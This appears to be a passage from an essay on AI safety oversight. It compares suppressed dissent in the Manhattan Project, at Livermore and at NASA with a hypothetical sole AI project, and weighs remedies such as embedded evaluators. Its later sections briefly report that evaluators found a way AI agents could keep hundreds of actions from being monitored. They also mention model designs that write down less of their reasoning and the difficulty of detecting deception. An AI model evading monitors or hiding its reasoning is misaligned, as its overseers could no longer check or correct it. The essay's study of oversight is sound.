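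The regulator could seriously underestimate the danger if he did not notice that dissenting researchers could no longer leave for another company. Suppose he orders an inspection whenever he thinks the chance of danger is above 20 per cent. If he still interpreted silence as he did when there were several companies, he would put the risk at 9 per cent and not inspect. If he used the correct figure of 29 per cent, he would inspect every system that nobody had complained about.

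## What became of dissenters in earlier secret or single-employer projects?

Outsiders have misread a dissenter's silence before. In October 1985 Roy Woodruff resigned as head of weapons research at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the laboratory's announcement that he wanted to devote himself to research. Two years later the public learned that he had resigned because he thought the physicist Edward Teller was misleading the White House about a new weapon. Woodruff said the laboratory's director had kept him from correcting the record.

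Woodruff's case is the closest historical match to a researcher who contests a premature safety declaration. He did secret work for a single customer, the federal government, and could not lawfully show the public his evidence. Earlier dissenters in the American nuclear programme faced similar constraints, as did the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger, although their work was not secret. None of them reversed the decision they objected to. Dissenters who could move to a university post generally lost the least, and technical claims were seriously challenged only when someone outside the dissenter's chain of command could see the evidence.

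### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the secret Manhattan Project laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, in 1944 with a British team under James Chadwick. He had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, and he asked to leave. Everyone agreed that the bomb was dangerous, but Rotblat disputed whether the work was still justified.

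Rotblat was able to leave because he had a post at Liverpool University to return to, but explaining his reasons was harder. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalled that when he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick dossier on him. It accused him of planning to go back to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could prove that much of it was invented, and the intelligence chief dropped the accusation. But he had met someone in Santa Fe against the security rules, though with Chadwick's permission, and this small breach made him vulnerable. In a project with strict rules, most people have probably broken one, and the breach may start to matter only when they become inconvenient to the project.

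According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, and he agreed to give a family reason. The Independent reports that they also forbade him to contact his former colleagues, and that the United States kept him out until 1964. By his account, other physicists at Los Alamos had similar doubts about carrying on, and some kept quiet because they feared for their careers. Because Rotblat had to hide his reason for leaving, they could not learn that a colleague had acted on the same doubts.

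The historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the story of Rotblat's departure apparently did not become public until Rotblat's own article, more than 40 years later (*The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, 2012). His memory may have faded by then, and some historians doubt parts of his account. CERN Courier calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than he described, but "no less noble". The evidence that officials stopped him from explaining himself comes largely from him. The bomb project continued without interruption.

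### The Chicago scientists

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago objected as a group and stayed in their jobs. The physicist James Franck had joined on the understanding that he could put his views to senior policymakers before anyone used the bomb. He chaired a committee of seven, which warned in a June 1945 report that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust in the United States and set off an arms race. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of foreign observers.

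Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with an aide. Days later a panel of four leading scientists, including Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no technical demonstration they could propose was likely to end the war, and the government kept to its plan.

Leo Szilard, who had been on Franck's committee, then drew up a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail. He and 69 colleagues signed the final version, dated 17 July. It went through army channels and reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was at Potsdam. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later, and there is no sign that Truman had seen the petition.

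The separation between laboratories also hindered the petition. Szilard asked Teller, then at Los Alamos, to collect signatures there. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who thought that scientists should not use their standing to make political pronouncements, and Teller did not circulate it. A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July suggests that the petitioners' views were not unusual there. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily. The most popular option, with 46 per cent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, although the wording was vague enough to cover quite different plans.

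None of this was illegal. The scientists were allowed to argue inside the project, and did, but their managers controlled how quickly their arguments were passed on and who read them. The secrecy also continued after the end of the war had removed its most obvious purpose. The army refused to let Szilard publish the petition, and it remained secret for more than a decade.

The scientists had much more influence once the bomb was public and they could go back to their universities. In the winter of 1945 they formed associations, lobbied Congress and helped to defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. In 1946 Congress put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge instead. Some of the same people had held the same worries before Hiroshima, but now they could talk to legislators and did not need the project's permission to earn a living. Victory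 had also made the government less desperate, so the scientists' new freedom may not explain all of the difference.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer, who had helped keep Szilard's petition out of Los Alamos, became the best-known dissenter of the next decade. After the war he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main panel of scientific advisers. In October 1949 the panel advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds and partly because it doubted that the existing design would work. Truman ordered the programme anyway in January 1950. The doubts about the design proved correct, and Stanislaw Ulam and Teller came up with a workable one only in 1951.

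Oppenheimer kept his clearance and went on advising the government until December 1953, when officials suspended the clearance and gave him a choice between giving up his role as a consultant and facing a hearing. He chose the hearing, which lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954, according to The Nation's *Learning to Love the Bomb*. The charges mostly concerned his communist friends and relatives, whom officials had known about for years, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. His chief lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's calls, including those with his lawyers, and passed what it learned to the Atomic Energy Commission.

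Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in hands other than Oppenheimer's. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted two to one against him, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had troubled it. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, but its majority cited his character and associations instead of the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant was due to run out the following day, and the commission could have let it lapse. The ruling therefore added little protection for secrets, but it showed every other adviser what could happen to them.

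The ruling against Oppenheimer ended his influence over policy and his access to secrets, but he kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private research centre that needed no clearances. A physicist without such a job would have lost far more from the same ruling.

Historians generally think the hearing made government scientists more cautious, but nobody can count the advice they withheld. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, told the board that the charges seemed to put a man on trial for his opinions. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed protests, and some of Teller's old friends refused to shake his hand, so testifying against a dissenter also carried a penalty. Open opposition survived. Hans Bethe, a Cornell professor who had worked on both bombs, argued for a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s and against missile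 defence in the 1960s. He held a university chair that the government could not take away. Caution was probably greatest among people whose jobs depended on their clearance, and they left the fewest records of it.

The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. Oppenheimer had been dead for 55 years.

### What Teller told Washington

Teller left Los Alamos in 1951, frustrated with its progress on the hydrogen bomb, and lobbied for a second weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore the following year. Because the state had a monopoly on weapons work, the only exit open to him was to persuade it to found a competitor. By the 1980s he was Livermore's most famous figure and could meet with the president.

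Livermore was then working on an X-ray laser. A nuclear explosion would energise thin rods, which would emit narrow beams of X-rays just before they were destroyed. The beams might disable missiles far away in space. Livermore called its first design Excalibur and a much brighter one, which existed mainly as calculations, Super-Excalibur. The laser was a prominent part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, President Reagan's plan for defending the country against missiles.

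Woodruff was responsible for the programme, but Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood also briefed officials directly. Woodruff objected to statements they made in 1983, 1984 and 1985. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, later examined the dispute. Their report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), is the fullest public account.

| What officials heard | Woodruff's objection | What GAO found |
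|---|---|---|
| Teller, December 1983: three test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | The agreement was only "qualitative", meaning looser | Three weeks later Woodruff himself called two of the three results quantitative |
| Teller, December 1983: the laser was ready for engineering | Scientists still had to do essential physics experiments | Woodruff's successor agreed with him |
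| Teller, December 1984: with luck, Super-Excalibur might be possible in principle within a few years | It was a paper weapon | Most scientists who gave an opinion thought this conceivable, or not impossible |
| Teller, December 1984: one laser the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy all the Soviet land-based missiles in its view | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | The director knew of no quantitative data to support it, and none to refute it |
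| Wood, April 1985: nuclear tests had reached a stated laser energy and efficiency | They had reached neither | Most scientists thought this technically correct, but on readings that Livermore later found to be wrong |

The first statement went to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. Woodruff wrote a correction six days later. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, said he would rather it not be sent, because Keyworth was a physicist and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist". Woodruff sent Keyworth a more cautious status report in January 1984 and met him briefly in February.

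The same thing happened a year later, when Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. Woodruff wrote in his unsent correction to Nitze that at current funding even the original Excalibur would not reach its target brightness that century. About $150 million more a year for several years could get it there in the foreseeable future, but a complete weapon would take further years and several billion dollars. Batzel told GAO that he did not dispute the physics. He objected to Woodruff asking Nitze for money, because requests were supposed to go through the Energy Department. That was a defensible reason to cut a paragraph, but hardly to hold back the whole letter.

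Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left no document behind. He never gave McFarlane his view, and after Wood briefed William Casey, the CIA's director, Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey. Woodruff was free to disagree inside Livermore and could reach some of the officials who mattered, but his director kept him from leaving a written objection that others could file with Teller's letters and check later. An official who looked up the correspondence would have found only Teller's optimistic account.

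### Woodruff's resignation and grievance

By late 1985 Woodruff felt that staying in charge lent his name to claims he thought were wrong, and he resigned without making his objections public. *Science* magazine had just reported problems with the laser, and he told a reporter that his resignation and the report were "absolutely unconnected". This may have been literally true, as his quarrel was with Teller and Batzel, but it would have misled newspaper readers about the dispute.

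Woodruff stayed at the laboratory. *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) describes his later complaint, which said that he moved to a small intelligence unit, where Batzel downgraded him to entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no work that would make him visible. The newspaper could not reach Batzel for comment. In April 1987 Woodruff filed a grievance with the University of California, which managed Livermore for the government. In a memo that later leaked, an acting coordinator of employee relations at the university proposed that officials advise him to rewrite the grievance in a more cumbersome form so that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

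Woodruff still kept the dispute inside the institution. In October 1987 somebody mailed copies of his letter and the memo to a group of scientists who mostly opposed Star Wars, and they gave the letter to the press. Woodruff confirmed that the copies were genuine and called their release "totally inappropriate". He could tell people that the government had been misled, but he refused to say which technical claims were false because that information was "legitimately classified".

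The leak achieved more in a few weeks than the grievance had in six months. Woodruff went to Washington to meet two members of Congress. The auditors opened their inquiry, and the university promised him a job of "suitable" status, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*. He became head of Livermore's work on verifying Soviet compliance with arms treaties.

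The job did not end Woodruff's difficulties. In July 1988 the energy secretary, John Herrington, said at Livermore that scientists should fight out such disagreements inside the laboratory. He thought opponents of missile defence were using Woodruff, and added, "I put my money on Dr. Teller". The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reports that Woodruff had by then put his house up for sale in case his position became impossible, and had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him. Livermore staff who agreed with Woodruff now knew that the head of the department that funded both weapons laboratories sided with Teller.

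### What the investigators checked

The Energy Department had already commissioned two inquiries, one from George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, another government weapons laboratory, and one from John Foster, a former director of Livermore. Both were insiders who knew the physics. In the spring of 1987 they concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals, not for the laboratory. Officials who had heard Teller and Wood told Foster that they had not felt misled. Dacey thought Batzel had been entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing, but conceded that written objections would have made the record more complete.

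Officials who have been misled may not know it, so their testimony is weak evidence. The university had also called the affair "a valid difference of opinion". Today, a warning described that way could fall outside the urgent concern procedure for intelligence staff.

The 1988 report went further than either inquiry and was less favourable to Woodruff than he must have hoped. Its main finding was that Livermore's official spokesmen, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. After Teller's letters of December 1984, for example, the programme's managers began to mention Super-Excalibur's much higher brightness in their own presentations. The scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed about whether Teller and Wood had been accurate.

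Teller's success may explain some of the similarity. Once he had promised Washington the brighter laser, a manager who wanted funding would have found it awkward to leave it out. The similarity also suggests that Woodruff was less cautious in 1984 than he remembered. The public record doesn't show which explanation is better, and both could be true.

GAO had the access that a dissenter would want an outside body to have. Its staff did fieldwork at Livermore and the Energy Department's headquarters, read classified files, questioned everyone involved and gave a member of Congress a secret briefing. But they did not try to find out who was right about the laser. They checked whether Teller's statements matched Livermore's official ones, which they did not verify. An auditor who compared an AI company's published safety claims with its internal slides could likewise find discrepancies without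 learning whether the slides were accurate.

Representative Fortney Stark called the report inaccurate and biased and asked the auditors to retract it. They refused in 1989, saying that some Livermore scientists might since have changed their minds but that the report accurately reflected what people had told them, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. Another House committee, under John Dingell, began looking into the affair. Dingell's staff accused the university's lawyers of harassing witnesses and obstructing the inquiry, which the university denied in a 36-page response, according to another *National Lab Briefs* item from that year.

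In February 1986 a House committee asked Batzel directly whether any quantitative data supported the claim about the desk-sized laser, and he said there were none. Woodruff had made almost exactly the same point in the letter that Batzel asked him not to send a year earlier.

### Did the second laboratory help?

Los Alamos did more than any inquiry to test Livermore's claims, because it could set off its own nuclear explosions. Livermore measured the laser by recording how brightly it lit up a set of beryllium reflectors. Soon after the December 1983 test, George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, pointed out that heat from the bomb could also make the reflectors glow. Nobody had calibrated the instrument for this, so the readings might be too high.

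In August 1984 Los Alamos added an X-ray laser to one of its own underground tests, measured it by different methods, and found little or no laser light. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos wrote to a Livermore manager that his colleagues doubted the laser had ever worked, and that Livermore's managers were losing credibility by not standing up to Teller and Wood. Los Alamos physicists later found that oxygen in the reflectors had been producing a false signal. In June 1985 a review that Livermore had ordered from one of its own scientists reached much the same conclusion.

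Livermore then revised the results it had presented to the missile defence office in June 1985, and gave a second briefing with the corrected data in July. The *Los Angeles Times* made the criticism public that November, as Livermore was preparing another test. Thirty members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the test. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*, the Pentagon answered that there was no reason to.

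An earlier audit, GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), supported the Pentagon. It accepted that past measurements had been inaccurate but found no "design flaw" in the instrument and no need for delay. It also reported that none of the critics in the newspaper's article doubted that lasing had occurred. These critics were participants or peer reviewers and generally supported the programme. This account of the criticism is much milder than Robinson's letter. The auditors could not explain in public why they rejected the charge of a design flaw, because the explanation was secret.

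The second laboratory helped to correct a measurement within about a year, but it did not stop the programme. It could repeat the experiment with different instruments, which no committee reading Livermore's papers could have done. Its staff also had a career reason to look for mistakes that Livermore's staff had reasons to overlook. In a sole project, only the project's own staff could have run such a test.

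The rivalry may also have caused some of the trouble. Livermore and Los Alamos drew on the same weapons budget, and encouraging reports about the laser helped Livermore win funding. A laboratory without a rival would have had less need to promise so much.

Los Alamos offered Woodruff less of an exit than a rival company would offer an AI researcher today. The University of California managed both Los Alamos and Livermore, where he worked, and the Energy Department funded both. If he had moved, he would have stayed in his profession, but he would have had the same ultimate employer, the same secrecy rules, and the same energy secretary backing Teller.

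Teller suffered very little for his optimism. In the summer of 1988, he and Wood returned to the White House to tell Reagan and Vice President George Bush about a new missile defence idea, Heppenheimer reports in *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab*. By the early 1990s the government had given up on the X-ray laser without building a weapon, which bore out Woodruff's forecast of "very unlikely".

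### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

The Challenger disaster is an example from an unclassified project. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the only company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. He had found that hot gas was getting past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the rockets' sections. In July 1985 he warned in a company memo that ignoring the problem could cost lives.

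On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had done the worst damage to the boosters' seals. NASA's managers challenged the engineers' reasoning and objected, correctly, that gas had also leaked past the seals on a warm day. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to discuss it privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation, and none of the engineers supported the change.

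NASA and Thiokol both accepted that the data were incomplete. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly and others testified that on the call before the Challenger launch, NASA expected the engineers to prove that it wasn't. The same reversal in an AI project can lead it to declare a system safe too early, on thin evidence, without anyone lying.

NASA wanted the recommendation to launch in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

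Only loyalty, fear for their jobs and a lack of time kept the engineers from telling a newspaper that night. They later told the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Boisjoly gave it his memos, and afterwards he said that Thiokol had cut him off from NASA and the redesign of the joint. The company also demoted McDonald, but after the commission's chairman publicly criticised Thiokol and members of Congress threatened its contracts, it restored him and put him in charge of the redesign. Boisjoly went on sick leave with stress that summer and never returned. A court dismissed his lawsuit against the company, and he made a second career lecturing on engineering ethics.

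The commission could compare the documents with the wreckage, and it concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months. Open speech made these outcomes possible and saved at least one career, but only after the accident had shown who was right.

### How rarely officials say why they resign

Dissenters may explain themselves less often than these stories suggest. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck examined the resignations of senior American officials between about 1900 and 1970 and found that fewer than one in ten had publicly protested against a policy. Many of the rest presumably had nothing to protest about, but some were certainly hiding a disagreement, such as officials who left over the Vietnam War with a polite letter.

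Weisband and Franck also compared the United States with Britain, where resigning ministers more often explain why they left. A British minister who resigns usually keeps a salaried seat in Parliament, where by custom she can give her reasons in a speech, and she may be back in the cabinet in a few years. An American cabinet secretary has no seat to return to. The next job will probably come from a president, a law firm or a company that values discretion, and Americans who protested in public seldom returned to high office. British ministers have better options after resigning, so their greater openness doesn't necessarily mean they are braver.

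An AI researcher who left a classified sole project would be in a weaker position than the American, because most officials who resign can still work in their profession.

### Comparing the cases

The table simplifies a good deal, particularly in the column on whether the decision changed.

| Case | Could they leave for similar work? | Could they lawfully explain themselves? | Could an outside body check the claim? | Did the decision change? |
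|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Yes, but in university physics | No | No | No |
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | Not during the war | Only inside the project until after Hiroshima | No | No |
| Oppenheimer, 1949–54 | Only outside secret work | His opinions, but not secret evidence | Congress's atomic energy committee, whose leaders wanted the hydrogen bomb | No |
| Woodruff, 1983–88 | Perhaps at Los Alamos, under the same funder | To cleared officials only | Los Alamos could; the auditors did not try | Livermore corrected its data; the programme went on |
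| Boisjoly, 1986 | Elsewhere in aerospace, in principle | Yes | Yes, after the accident | Not the launch; NASA later redesigned the joint |

Being able to leave affected who could keep arguing, though it did not by itself change any of these decisions. Bethe could campaign for decades from Cornell, and the Chicago scientists were far more effective once they were back at their universities. Woodruff, who wanted to remain a weapons scientist, kept his complaint private for two years.

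Permission to speak helped dissenters less than one might expect. Boisjoly was allowed to object and was overruled the same evening. The Chicago scientists could speak freely to their superiors, but their superiors could take their time responding. Permission mattered more later, when someone with power asked for the evidence and the dissenter was allowed to provide it.

Outside checks made the clearest difference, but only when the checkers could test the claim directly. Los Alamos could set off its own bomb, and the Challenger commission could examine the wreckage. The auditors at Livermore had only the laboratory's papers and opinions, and their report did not settle the technical dispute.

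Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and they aren't a fair sample. All are American and come from weapons programmes or a space agency. We know about them because the dispute became public, usually after the dissenter had lost. When a manager listens to an objection and quietly orders another test, no hearing follows, so the record probably makes dissent look less effective than it is. The record also omits people who never spoke up, and including them would make secrecy look worse.

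AI differs from weapons in two ways that affect the comparison. Woodruff's dispute was over whether a weapon would work. If Teller was wrong, the government wasted money and perhaps negotiated badly, whereas a sole AI project that wrongly declared its system safe could do harm directly. A second laboratory could also measure the X-ray laser's brightness, and although physicists disagreed about the instrument, they agreed on what it was supposed to record. Researchers have no comparable measurement for whether an AI model is deceiving them, so even a well-equipped rival might repeat every test without settling the dispute between the dissenter and her managers.

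## What could take the place of the missing exit?

Woodruff's objections got a practical test because Los Alamos could set off its own bomb. The designers of a sole project would have to create a similar check on purpose. They would also have to replace what a rival employer provides, which is to make a dissenter's threat to leave believable, limit how much her managers can hurt her, and give outsiders access to experts who can judge her evidence. No arrangement that companies or governments have tried would replace all of this.

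### Outside evaluators inside the project

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, on its equipment, but answers to an outside organisation that reports publicly on what she finds. She mainly makes up for the information lost when dissenting researchers have nowhere else to go.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had started giving METR "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's *An update on independent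 evaluators* (2026) also asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company.

Anthropic excluded architectures because it thought they were especially likely to leak. But the OpenAI researchers dismissed this autumn had been arguing about architectures, because some new designs let a model reason while writing less down. Evaluators working under Anthropic's terms could presumably measure how much a finished model writes down, but they could not examine a planned design that would make it write less.

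Embedded evaluators have found faults. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a trick agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults in its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

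Evaluators have also publicly challenged a safety claim. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. But this kind of check depends on which version of a claim outsiders see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In a classified project, most people would see only the public version.

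OpenAI's later programme is more restrictive. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and in November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models' behaviour or inner workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides its requests for more access, and bars it from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce can, however, report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

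The rules on talking to employees matter most to a dissenter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. Some control over conversations is reasonable for a company with secrets, but a researcher could not warn Apollo in confidence, because OpenAI would learn of her approach before Apollo heard her concern.

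A determined leadership could hinder evaluators without throwing them out, by giving them too little time. OpenAI at first did this after the attack on Hugging Face, when it planned a two-day visit that grew to six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

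Evaluators may also restrain themselves. METR and Redwood told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that while drafting their report on that attack, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in again. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several companies, METR admits that its need for good relations affected its judgement calls. It let companies withdraw without the withdrawal being made public, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but if there were only one project to evaluate, it would depend even more on that project's goodwill.

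A law could reduce that dependence by making access a right. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed an easily checked rule requiring that a METR evaluator have access to any model that at least ten people at a company can use. Leaders could evade the rule by limiting access to nine people, but nine people could not do much with a frontier system.

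### A second safety team

A second safety team would redo the project's work rather than review it, as embedded evaluators do. It would have its own staff, budget and access to the models, and its task would be to find out whether the project's safety declaration was wrong. The team would inform outsiders, and if it could hire from the project, it would also restore some of a dissenter's bargaining power, because she could transfer to it and continue studying frontier models.

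The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven people, after foam struck its wing at launch. Engineers had asked three times for images of the damage, but managers had not pursued the requests. The investigators recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA then set up an engineering and safety centre outside the shuttle programme, and later gave its chief engineers a separate line of authority.

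AI companies have come closest to providing a second team by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025 and published the results that August. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two had come close to an agreement on such tests. This check would be impossible in a country with only one developer. Outside money could pay for some of a second team's staff. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months this year, and it takes no payment from companies for its risk assessments, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. At $1 million a year each, that sum would employ about 71 researchers for one year, with nothing left for computing power. A government would probably have to fund a second team that could train and test models at the project's scale.

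The benefit of a second team depends on how much its methods differ from the project's. Suppose the project's own tests miss the fault in 20 of every 100 unsafe systems. An equally good second team whose mistakes were unrelated to the project's would miss four of those 20. But if no existing test could detect ten of the 20 faults, the second team would miss those ten and two of the others, 12 in all. Research on deception in AI models is new, so the higher figure seems more realistic, and the team would need money to invent tests as well as to run them.

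Leaders could undermine a second team by giving it models late, or by appointing a head who hoped for a job in the project. They could also leave its budget separate but make it run everything on the project's computers, where managers could see each test in advance. But a team whose funding depends on finding faults has a reason to exaggerate them, just as Livermore had a reason to exaggerate its laser. The legislature could fund the team for several years at a time, regardless of what it found.

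### Official ways to disagree

Formal dissent procedures are the oldest of these arrangements. They are meant to give dissenters a hearing without punishment, which mainly replaces the protection they lose when they have nowhere else to go. Their results have been modest.

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, usually made up of three experts, with one chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Staff usually file no more than a handful a year.

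In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the chief resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that newly discovered earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed, and that it should shut until its owner proved otherwise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected his opinion, and then his appeal in September 2014. Another engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, warned in the early 1990s that cracked tubes in reactors' steam generators might fail in an accident. It took until 2001 for the commission's independent advisory committee to agree that several of his concerns needed more work, though it judged the existing rules adequate. Experts reviewed both men's concerns, but neither man's objection stopped any reactor from running during the review.

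The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, lets diplomats send criticism of policy directly to the department's senior leaders. The rules forbid reprisals and promise a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. Diplomats seem to use it more when criticism is welcome. They sent about 28 messages in 1977 and about five in 1982, after a change of president.

In June 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not change his policy. In January 2017 about 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. His spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go". In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse quickly and asked for a faster evacuation. The secretary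 of state read their message, and the government announced evacuation flights the next day, though it must already have been planning them. The government did not change the withdrawal date, and Kabul fell a month later.

After Columbia, NASA gave engineers a formal way to take a disagreement up the chain of command, as far as the agency's head if necessary. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. This prevents a manager from retelling the argument in his own words, as happened to the engineers who wanted images of Columbia's wing. NASA doesn't seem to publish how often people use the procedure, so its success rate is unknown.

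Hirschman concluded that managers have a short-term interest in turning criticism into a safety valve. His example of how the White House tamed its Vietnam doubters came from James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy under President Johnson. One of the doubters became the official devil's advocate. His colleagues listened to him at intervals, discounted what he said and felt they had been fair, and he felt he had done his duty.

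A sole project could easily do the same with a well-paid chief sceptic who spoke at every release meeting. Rotating the role would help a little, since nobody could dismiss an objection as the same person's usual complaint. Requiring leaders to answer each objection with evidence, and counting how often an objection led to another test, would help more. If none did for years, an overseer would have good reason to suspect that the procedure only let dissenters vent.

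### Attaching the dissent to the declaration

A dissent procedure usually sends an objection to managers. A rule could also require the project to attach the unedited objection to the safety declaration, so that everyone who received the declaration would receive the objection.

NASA did something close to this in 2006. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor signed the launch certificate but added notes explaining their objection. They accepted the decision partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. He did make the decision openly and in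 his own name, knowing their objections.

In a secret project, leaders could attach the dissent to a document that few people would read. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. In it, the State Department's analysts disagreed with the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and Energy Department experts disputed that some aluminium tubes, a main piece of evidence, were meant for that programme. The public version mentioned that some specialists had doubts about the tubes but left out the State Department's broader dissent. Congress voted to authorise war that month, and inspectors later found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

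Requiring evaluators to sign that they agree or disagree could give regulators information that the absence of public departures no longer provides. In the earlier example, a regulator who initially estimated a 30 per cent chance of danger learned almost nothing when nobody left publicly. Suppose instead that three evaluators must sign, and that each independently disagrees 60 per cent of the time if a system is unsafe and 10 per cent of the time if it is safe. Out of 1,000 systems, all three would approve about 19 unsafe ones and 510 safe ones. Unanimous approval would therefore lower the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger to about 4 per cent.

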